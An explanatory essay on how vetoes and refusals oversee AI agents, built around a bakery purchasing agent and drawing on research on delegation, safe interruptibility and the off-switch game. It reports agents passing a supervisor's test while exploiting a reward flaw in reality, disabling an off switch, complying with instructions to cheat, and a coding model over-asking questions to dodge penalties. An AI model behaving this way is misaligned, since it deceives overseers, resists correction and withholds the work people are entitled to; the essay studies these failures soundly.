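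Congress has also used weaker tools, such as requiring an agency to report a planned action and wait, say, 45 days before taking it. The delay gives members of Congress time to object or pass a law, and the agency may change its plans after hearing from them. Such a conversation conveys far more information than a refusal, but it requires an agent that can take part in it.

A sunset clause ends an agency's power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, so an agency that wants to keep the power has a reason to cooperate. The clause also limits the harm when circumstances change, for example when a new technology lets an agency use an old power in ways Congress never intended. An expiry date could be at least as useful for an AI agent, because the permission would run out whether or not the agent wanted to keep it. The owner would have to spend time on each renewal, as Congress does, but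 could also use it to rewrite the mandate.

The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators think *Chadha* helped presidents gain power at the expense of Congress, while others think Congress found enough ways around it. If the second group is right, the formal veto may have done little that Congress could not do through funding and conversation. We can't test this directly because we can't observe the same federal government both with and without the veto.

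### Forbidding without guiding

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress a lawful way to block regulations. Agencies must report new rules to Congress, which can then disapprove them by a joint resolution under a faster procedure. The president has to sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each house must override his veto. Presidents rarely want to block their own agencies' rules, so Congress has used the Act to overturn rules from a previous administration.

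Once Congress has disapproved a rule under the Act, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a later law allows it. The veto therefore also blocks some future rules, unlike an ordinary refusal, which leaves the bakery's agent free to send the same order the next morning. However, the Act doesn't define "substantially the same". It also fixes the wording of the resolution, which names the rule and declares that it has no force, so Congress can't use the resolution to explain what was wrong.

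The first rule overturned under the Act was a long regulation on ergonomics. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had issued it in November 2000 to reduce injuries from lifting and repetitive movements. Congress disapproved it in March 2001, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution. OSHA then had to work out what it was still allowed to do. A narrower rule for a few dangerous industries might have been different enough, or Congress might have objected to any rule on the subject. Members had given differing reasons in debate, and the resolution included none of them.

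OSHA turned to voluntary guidelines and issued no replacement rule in the next two decades. The veto clearly blocked the original rule, but the ban may not account for all of OSHA's later inaction. The new administration had opposed the rule too, and might not have written another one even if the law had allowed it.

A ban like this would cause similar trouble in the bakery. Suppose the software never repeats an order that is "substantially the same" as one the owner has refused. After she refuses 200 kg of almond flour, it has to decide whether 190 kg counts as the same order, and whether 200 kg from another mill does. A strict reading could stop it from buying almond flour she wants, while a loose one would let it send her a slightly different order every morning. The supplier could settle this by writing down which features of an order matter, but the veto was supposed to make such a standard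 unnecessary.

### Rules, examples and goals

The supplier could define the mandate of the bakery's AI agent with explicit rules, examples of past orders or a broad goal. Rules leave the agent the least discretion and goals leave it the most. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how this choice affects what people ask a machine to do.

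Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make money by reporting a six every time. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they gave it their wishes:

| How the participant delegated | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
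| Explicit rules for each roll | Every rule gives the true number | About 75% |
| Choice among three sets of example data | The set in which reports match the rolls | About 50% |
| A dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | The "maximize accuracy" end | About 15% |

These shares describe what people asked for, not how the program behaved. They come from an experiment with 597 participants. Another experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

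Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes rules must tell the machine outright to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups' honesty was also measured differently. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who moved it a single notch from there counted as a partial cheater. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The measure therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though the exact gap between 50% and 15% may not mean much.

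The experiments also show that some people left gaps in the mandate because they liked what the machine might do with them. A veto may not fill such gaps, because it relies on the overseer to refuse bad decisions that she didn't foresee. If the bakery's agent got cheap flour by lying to a mill, an owner who profited from the lie might approve the order without asking how the agent got the price. Her veto protects her own interests, but it protects the mill only if she cares about it.

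Participants could not approve or refuse the machine's individual reports, so the experiments don't show what a veto would have changed. A veto might have made some participants more honest, because a person who has to approve "the die shows one, report six" can no longer claim not to know what the machine is doing. Or participants might have approved whole batches without looking.

### How agents fill the gaps

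In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share among people who wrote rules. Across the die task and a task about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply. Machine agents carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

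This fits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account of the mover and the vase. Many of the human agents applied a norm against lying, even though their instructions didn't include it and following it cost them money. The AI models did this much less often.

Köbis and colleagues then added written warnings that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, that reporting the die roll inaccurately is dishonest, or, most bluntly, that the model was not permitted to misreport a roll under any circumstances. The blunt ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. In the die task, three of the four models still mostly cheated under every other arrangement. A general principle was therefore less effective than a specific prohibition, which somebody can write only if they foresee the case.

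The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which developers have since replaced, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence about newer models. The researchers' method would still be useful for testing whether a particular agent fills gaps in its mandate as a decent employee would.

### Written scopes for AI agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and much of it covers what a model should do when its instructions don't address a situation. It ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines come last and apply only until someone indicates otherwise. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

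Guidelines can fill gaps in advance without binding anyone. OpenAI writes down its best guess about what people want, and those people can correct it. When two of OpenAI's highest rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That default suits a chatbot but may not suit an agent in the middle of a job, because stopping halfway can also do harm.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where necessary. Asking "Should I sort these files or delete them?" lets the user choose, while a request for approval such as "Delete 340 files?" only lets her refuse. An overseer with only a veto can answer only requests for approval, so an agent that is unsure what she wants has to make one proposal after another.

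OpenAI also wants its models to limit side effects. They should avoid irreversible actions where they can, keep their actions in proportion to the task and prevent unpleasant surprises, while still finishing the work reasonably fast. Models have to weigh these considerations, and none settles a case by itself. In the 2026 account, OpenAI explains that even a very intelligent model can't derive the right behavior from "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about the trade-offs. But it doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters. As models become more autonomous, it expects trust to depend increasingly on dispositions such as respecting the scope of their autonomy (the range of decisions they may make without asking).

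In the Agent Payments Protocol, the conditions in the Intent Mandate set the agent's scope for purchases made while the user is away. A user who is present to approve each cart can catch what the conditions left out. If they allow flour under $2 a kilogram and the cart contains flour from a rival's mill, she can reject it if she recognizes the mill. When she is away, the agent decides whatever the Intent Mandate leaves open. A cautious user could write narrow conditions for purchases in her absence and leave unusual purchases until she is back.

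Someone then has to decide which purchases are unusual. If the agent decides, frequent questions are probably not enough reason for the owner to trust it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether an AI system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign of its alignment, since a badly aligned system loses more when it is overruled. But they warn that a system could ask about decisions on which it already agrees with the human and carry out the others without asking. The bakery's agent could send the owner a dozen questions about paper bags and still buy from the rival without asking.

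### When a written mandate does not bind

Even when a mandate says what the overseer wants, an agent may depart from it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the document, or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

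OpenAI has little to gain from admitting this, which makes the admission fairly credible. It also reports that its newer models follow the document better than its older ones in tests built from it. It believes most of the improvement is real, although some of the rules in the tests were written after the older models were released.

An employer can usually take a human buyer to court for ignoring a clear term in his contract, which gives the buyer a reason to keep to it. A written mandate for an AI agent has no such threat behind it, so it works only to the extent that training, or software around the agent, makes the agent follow it. For example, an agent may exceed a $500 limit in its written instructions unless the payment system enforces that limit.

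One reason to keep a veto even over an agent with an excellent mandate is that the owner can refuse 200 kg of almond flour whether the mandate left out nuts or the agent ignored a line about them. But she can't tell from the order which happened, and the remedies differ. If the mandate left out nuts, the supplier should add a line about them. If the line was already there, adding another probably won't help, and the supplier has to retrain the agent or put a filter between it and the mills.

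## What an agent can learn from being vetoed

An owner who keeps vetoing almond flour may hope the agent will eventually stop proposing it, without anyone rewriting its mandate. Whether the agent stops depends on how much information her vetoes carry and what the software does with them.

### How much information a refusal carries

As in the search for one order among 1,000, the number of answers the agent needs depends on what it proposes. If the owner has one of 1,024 equally likely mandates in mind, an instruction can identify it in 10 bits (binary digits), because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An agent that learns only from approvals and refusals needs 10 proposals if it chooses them well, and as many as 1,023 if it chooses them badly.

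A good purchasing agent has little reason to choose informative proposals. If the chance of a refusal is p, her answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is a full bit only when approval and refusal are equally likely. If she refuses one order in ten, each answer carries about 0.47 bits, and if she refuses one in a hundred, about 0.08. At that rate the agent would need more than 120 orders to collect 10 bits. To learn quickly, it would have to keep sending her orders that she refuses half the time.

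A refusal also doesn't show the agent what would have been right. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much difference this makes. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S possibilities for each step. An order for the bakery could have the same structure, with five parts (flour, amount, mill, day and packaging) and four options for each. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible orders, and the owner wants exactly one.

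Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the longest series of proposals in which the value of each one is still uncertain after the feedback on those before it:

| What the owner sends back | How the difficulty grows | With five parts and four options |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or refusal of the whole order | Sᴸ | 1,024 |
| The position of the first wrong part | S × L | 20 |
| A correction of the first wrong part | L | 5 |
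| The whole correct order | Constant | 1 |

These are upper limits that leave out constant factors, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The biggest gain comes from letting the owner tap the first wrong part of the order. The tap is still a refusal, since it doesn't name anything to buy instead. A supplier could therefore add it to help the agent learn more from refusals without giving the owner the power to instruct.

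Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can interpret the feedback and that the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. If the bakery's agent never considers that nuts might be the problem, it can keep attributing refusals of almond flour to the price for years.

### Learning rules that ignore a block

An agent's learning rule may also not use the information in a veto. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to collect more reward. The usual theory assumes that whatever action the agent chooses actually happens, which is false when a human vetoes it.

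*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, to cases where someone can change or block the agent's chosen action. The standard model has states s, actions a, a reward R(s, a), rules for how each action changes the state, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this equals π(a | s). If the bakery owner refuses almond flour, P_A moves the probability of ordering it to "no order".

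Many learning rules keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. After each step, the rule moves the estimate toward

R + γQ(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is a next action. The rules differ in which next action they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table, whether or not the overseer would allow it.
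- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the agent's own policy, as if nobody would block it. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens next, after any block.

Direct reward maximization needs no such table. It tries whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward with the blocks in place. Evolution strategies, for example, repeatedly vary a policy and select the better versions.

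Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody blocked anything. Empirical Sarsa may not converge, but if it does, the agent accounts for blocks at later steps and ignores them at the current step. The best policy under direct reward maximization accounts for blocks at both current and later steps.

Suppose the bakery's agent opens an account with one of two mills on Monday and places an order on Tuesday. Mill A sells almond flour, which earns the agent a reward of 10, and rye, which earns 8. Mill B sells only wheat, which earns 6. The owner now refuses all almond flour, and a refused order earns nothing. The agent has learned these rewards in earlier weeks, when she approved everything. If the one-day delay hardly matters, the rules lead to the following behavior:

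| Learning rule | Monday | Tuesday's proposal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Mill A | Almond flour, which she refuses | 0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Mill B | Wheat | 6 |
| Direct reward maximization | Mill A | Rye | 8 |

The Q-learning agent proposes almond flour every week. After a refusal, it updates the value of "no order", since that is what happened, and leaves the high value of almond flour unchanged. Her veto therefore blocks its orders without changing what it proposes. The empirical Sarsa agent learns to avoid the mill where its orders don't go through, but it would propose almond flour again if somebody opened an account for it at mill A. Only direct reward maximization leads the agent to change the order itself. Even that change may not last, because if she stops refusing while the agent is still experimenting, it can discover that ordering almond flour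 is rewarded again.

The convergence proofs require the agent to carry out every action in every state again and again. An owner who always refuses almond flour makes this impossible. The results therefore apply better to an overseer who blocks only some of the agent's attempts at an action than to one who has blocked every attempt from the start.

### Agents that should not learn from interruptions

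Designers sometimes want an agent to learn nothing from being blocked. Orseau and Armstrong introduced "safely interruptible" agents in 2016 for this purpose. If interruptions reduce an agent's reward, it may learn to prevent them, and if they bring more reward than carrying on, it may learn to seek them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes the aim as an agent that does neither. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training. The car shouldn't learn to rely on her, because she won't be there later.

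*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definition that an agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would eventually collect as much reward as possible if the interruptions stopped for good. The agent has to explore, so it can't be interrupted constantly while it is learning, but the probability of interruption can approach 1 over time. Q-learning meets the definition if its exploration satisfies certain conditions. Orseau and Armstrong also modified Sarsa to ignore interruptions.

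The bakery owner usually wants the agent to learn from her vetoes. If she refuses almond flour because a school has asked for bread without nuts, a safely interruptible agent should, by definition, go back to ordering it once she stops checking. But if she halts the agent on a Tuesday because a technician is repairing the phone line, she doesn't want it to learn to avoid Tuesdays. With only two buttons, she can't tell the agent which blocks to learn from.

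In their main experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In either place, the agent could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. An honest agent earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and an agent that exploited the flaw earned 1 more in each. When an agent entered the real task, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, which subtracted 3 from the agent's reward.

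| Learning rule | What the agent learned to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task and try the exploit everywhere, so that the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and use the exploit there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose the real task, behave honestly in the simulation and use the exploit in reality | 3 |

Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs, and none learned to do the real task honestly. The evolution strategies learned to pass the supervisor's test while keeping the behavior the test was supposed to prevent. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Similarly, an owner who sees almond flour on her phone every morning at least knows what her agent is set up to pursue.

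They also used two grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. The agents that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and those that had disabled it avoided the whisky. Both the supervisor and the whisky change what the agent does, and a learning rule that takes account of one change also takes account of the other. Designers can sometimes get an agent that leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment.

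*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference to whether a method learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but behaves like off-policy Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the difference depends on which equation the learning rule eventually satisfies. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small problems in which the agent can keep a complete table of action values, so they are only a rough guide to agents built on large neural networks.

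### Avoiding the harm or avoiding the block

An overseer's vetoes change what an agent proposes only if its learning rule takes account of them. But an agent that learns from vetoes learns to lose less reward to them, and it can do so either by giving up what the overseer objects to or by pursuing it in ways she refuses less often. The learning rule favors whichever brings more reward. Trial and error is enough for this, so the agent doesn't need to predict her decisions as a strategic proposer would.

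A count of refusals won't show which has happened, so somebody has to check whether the harm itself has become rarer, for example by auditing a sample of the orders she approved. The risk is smaller when her refusals closely match the harm, and when the agent has some reason to do the job well besides avoiding refusals.

### Turning blocks into a training signal

Researchers have tried to make agents learn more from being blocked by adding a penalty. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described an early method that only removed catastrophic actions from the agent's options and was meant to disturb its learning as little as possible. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a negative reward for having tried it. After about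 four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen simple catastrophes, the agents caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed late in training because the agent found a way of dying that raised its score and that the classifier didn't recognize. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training examples, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

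The penalties didn't permanently teach the agents to avoid catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. They attribute the attempts to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what an agent learned earlier. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it received few penalties to reinforce that behavior. When the researchers removed the block and kept only the penalty, the agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes.

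Rare refusals are also expensive to collect. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. If the agent had been cautious enough to try a catastrophic action only once in 100,000 decisions, collecting the same training set would have taken about 110 days. The owner who refuses one order in a hundred has a milder form of this problem.

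In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) used interventions as the agent's only reward. The action just before an intervention gets −1 and every other action gets 0. They reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes just before a crash has correctly noticed the danger, but a car that learned to copy her would learn to brake late instead of learning to avoid the situation.

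In a simulated hopping task used by Luo and colleagues, the overseer's own policy scored about 15 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. An agent that learned from this overseer's interventions scored 108, whereas one that imitated the overseer's corrections scored 25. Much of the information was in the timing of the interventions. When the simulated overseer intervened at random, the score fell to 75, and in a robotic-hand task with a similarly weak overseer, it fell from 64 to 28. With a real person supervising, a robot arm trained by the same method took 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded every time in the final evaluation. But the agent had more to learn from than refusals, because the overseer could also take over the controls for a few steps and training could start with some existing data.

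In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested a purer veto, an emergency stop that ends the attempt. They asked which policies remain if an agent only tries to avoid being stopped. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. If she stops only a single bad action in a single state, a huge number remain, and many of them fail at the task. Luo and colleagues' method gives the agent no reason to prefer one of these to another. In a simulated moon landing where the overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, the agent learned to stay away from the ground.

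The bakery's equivalent is an agent that avoids refusals by ordering nothing. Pronovost and colleagues prevent this by starting with a policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task. They then train a new policy π to maximize the discounted sum of

−φ(s, a) − ωD(π, π₀)

over time, where φ is the probability that the overseer stops the action, D measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old policy's, and ω sets how much that matters. The agent drops what she stops and otherwise stays close to what it did before. This version landed. It also held up better when the stop came after a delay.

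A further test supports their explanation. They built a starting policy by training only on the stop signal, so it contained no other information about the task. It succeeded almost half the time, and their method didn't improve it. Refusals seem to work best as corrections to an agent that has already learned a reasonable mandate, and they can't make up for the lack of one. But all the overseers in these experiments were simulated, and most judged each action by how much worse it was than the best one, which a bakery owner can't do.

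Other recent work on robots mostly lets people take over the controls, and assumes less about the quality of their judgment. *GAINS* (2026) is a learning method for interventions that come late or inconsistently, and *Q-OIL* (2026) draws on an analysis of real human corrections, which were often not the best available. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a second learning agent decide when and how to step in, and keeps the person as a backstop. All three methods give the robot more to learn from than a bare refusal, but they are also less like a veto.

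### How long a refusal lasts in a language-model agent

An agent built on a large language model usually doesn't learn in this way while it works. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while customers use it. The effect of a refusal then depends on where the software puts it:

| Where the refusal goes | Which orders it can affect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The owner's orders in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the software drops that part |
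| A memory or instruction file | The owner's orders whenever the agent loads the file | Until someone changes or deletes the entry |
| Training data | Every customer's orders | Until later training overrides it |

If the software writes the refusal into the conversation, the model can use it for the next order. One refusal may be enough, because the model's training already covered the reasons bakeries refuse flour. Xu and colleagues study this kind of learning, in which the weights don't change. They found that prompting a model again after each piece of feedback was not always reliable. Their method, which has the model generate several hypotheses and check them against the feedback, did better than standard prompting in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. A purchasing agent could use it to list the price, the quantity, the nuts and the mill as possible objections, then choose an order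 whose approval or refusal would help tell them apart. The agent starts a new conversation without any of this information unless the software has saved it.

A memory file carries the refusal over to later conversations, but someone or something has to put it into words. The entry "She refused 200 kg of almond flour on March 3" doesn't include her reason. If the agent instead writes "Never order nuts", it adds a rule to its own mandate based on one refusal. If the owner objected only to the price, the agent may never propose almond flour again, and she can't correct the mistake by refusing orders it doesn't propose. She could correct it by editing the file, but that would be giving an instruction rather than using a veto.

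Training changes a model's weights. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, has trained its Tab model on users' approvals and refusals. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. It handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so Cursor has many of these decisions to learn from.

Jain illustrates the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

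0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula is more complicated, but its developers also decide how much a refusal counts. With a penalty of 0.75 and a reward of 0.25, the same refusals would teach the model to show nothing unless the chance of acceptance was above 75%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor about as much as before, they accepted roughly the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned when to show nothing. This is still steering, because the model itself changed. Jain contrasts it with an older design of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, which reportedly used a separate filter to hide low-scoring suggestions.

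Each refusal is useful for training only briefly. Cursor's method needs users' decisions about the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to collect new decisions after every update. In 2025 one round took one and a half to two hours. A single user's refusals also have very little effect among millions. If one bakery refuses almond flour because of a school while a hundred others buy it, a model trained on all of them will probably keep proposing it to everyone.

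Training on approvals can also reward the wrong thing. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimizes for accepted text that stays in the code. In the bakery, this would mean counting the orders that the owner approves and doesn't later cancel.

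Cursor has since trained Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The effects are small and the figures are Cursor's own, but the data come from real users rather than simulated overseers.

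Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalize asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often the model made edits, and it fixed the problem by changing the reward. A bakery agent trained only on refusals could drift the same way toward ordering nothing, and the owner couldn't use a veto to measure how often it placed orders or to change what it was rewarded for.

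For a later version, Cursor added feedback in words. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single reward at the end of a long task is a poor guide to which of hundreds of steps went wrong, so the developers insert a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of available tools after the model has called one that doesn't exist. They record how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that step, then train the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The lasting change in behavior therefore comes from feedback that is much closer to an instruction than to a veto.

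## When an agent has reason to wait for approval

The owner can't refuse or correct an order she never sees, so the agent can't learn anything from her about it. Since some orders may never reach her phone, it matters whether the agent would ask for her approval even when nothing forced it to. An agent that only pursues its own goal seems to have no reason to ask, because a refusal can only hinder it.

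### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which an agent has a reason to wait for approval. In its model, a robot is considering an action on a human's behalf but isn't sure she would like the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She can't change the action or suggest another, so her off switch is a veto over a single proposal.

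The bakery's agent has no bias, meaning its payoff is whatever an action is worth to the owner. Suppose it has found a cheap batch of spelt flour. The order is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Ordering nothing is worth 0.

| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Order at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Drop the idea | | 0 |
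| Ask and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is better by 4 because she refuses the order exactly when it would be bad, and an agent that wants what she wants loses nothing when she refuses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

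The agent gains from waiting only if her answer is linked to the value of the order. If she approved 60% of orders at random, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than ordering at once, because her refusals would stop good and bad orders alike.

Real overseers fall somewhere in between. If she makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

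At e = 0.1 that is 5. At e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as ordering at once, and beyond that the agent serves her better by not waiting. The break-even point moves with the agent's confidence:

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Order at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
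| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

With gains and losses of equal size, the agent should wait only if the owner would be wrong less often than the agent itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

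Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows when the agent is less sure and when her approvals follow the value closely. The second is the value that would be lost if she overruled the agent at random. The second term is larger in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure how to drive there and the toddler is a very poor judge of driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

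### Objections to the premises

The result holds only if the agent wants what the owner wants, is unsure what that is, and has good reason to think that the owner knows better. All three premises are open to doubt.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects to the premise that the agent pursues the human's interests, because nobody yet knows how to make an agent do this. An owner who had such an agent would also need her veto much less.

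The result still holds when the agent has a small bias. Suppose the supplier's training makes each order worth an extra c to the agent. Ordering at once is then worth 2 + c to it, and waiting for an owner who never errs is worth 6 + 0.6c, so it still waits as long as c is below 10. Above 10, even a bad order is worth more to the agent than no order, so every refusal leaves it worse off. The argument therefore gives the owner the least assurance about strongly biased agents, whose orders she most needs to veto.

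An agent that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for approval, as the last row of the table shows, and loses something if the owner ever makes a mistake. An agent that starts out unsure may also become confident after a thousand approvals, and then it no longer has reason to wait even for an owner who errs only once in ten orders.

The agent might also find the answer elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. Suppose the agent could work out her answer from old invoices, at a cost of 1. That would be worth 5, whereas waiting for an owner who errs one time in five is worth 4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that this kind of deference depends on where else the agent can get the information and on how well its confidence matches the facts.

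Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent does most for its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt does more harm when the agent has many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. Overconfidence is harmful too. Suppose the agent believes that the spelt order is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the owner errs one time in ten. The agent orders at once, because it expects 9 from ordering and 8.5 from waiting. In fact, ordering at once is worth 2 and waiting would have been worth 5.

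The value of waiting also depends on the default. The game sets the value of being switched off at 0. If a refusal left the bakery as badly off as a bad order would, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without approval, even if the owner never made a mistake.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. The bakery owner doesn't, because only the agent has read the café bookings. The agent, in turn, may not know about the school that wants nut-free bread. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. It keeps the other favorable assumptions, including that the human is rational and that the agent wants exactly what she wants.

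If the human knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always wait without loss, and if the agent knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. When each knows something the other doesn't, even this ideal agent sometimes does better by not waiting.

In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

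| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1, because nothing gets deleted | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The overall average is 1.

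The pair can do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Her veto makes the result worse for the older code because she would refuse the code on the computer where it works and approve it on the one where it fails.

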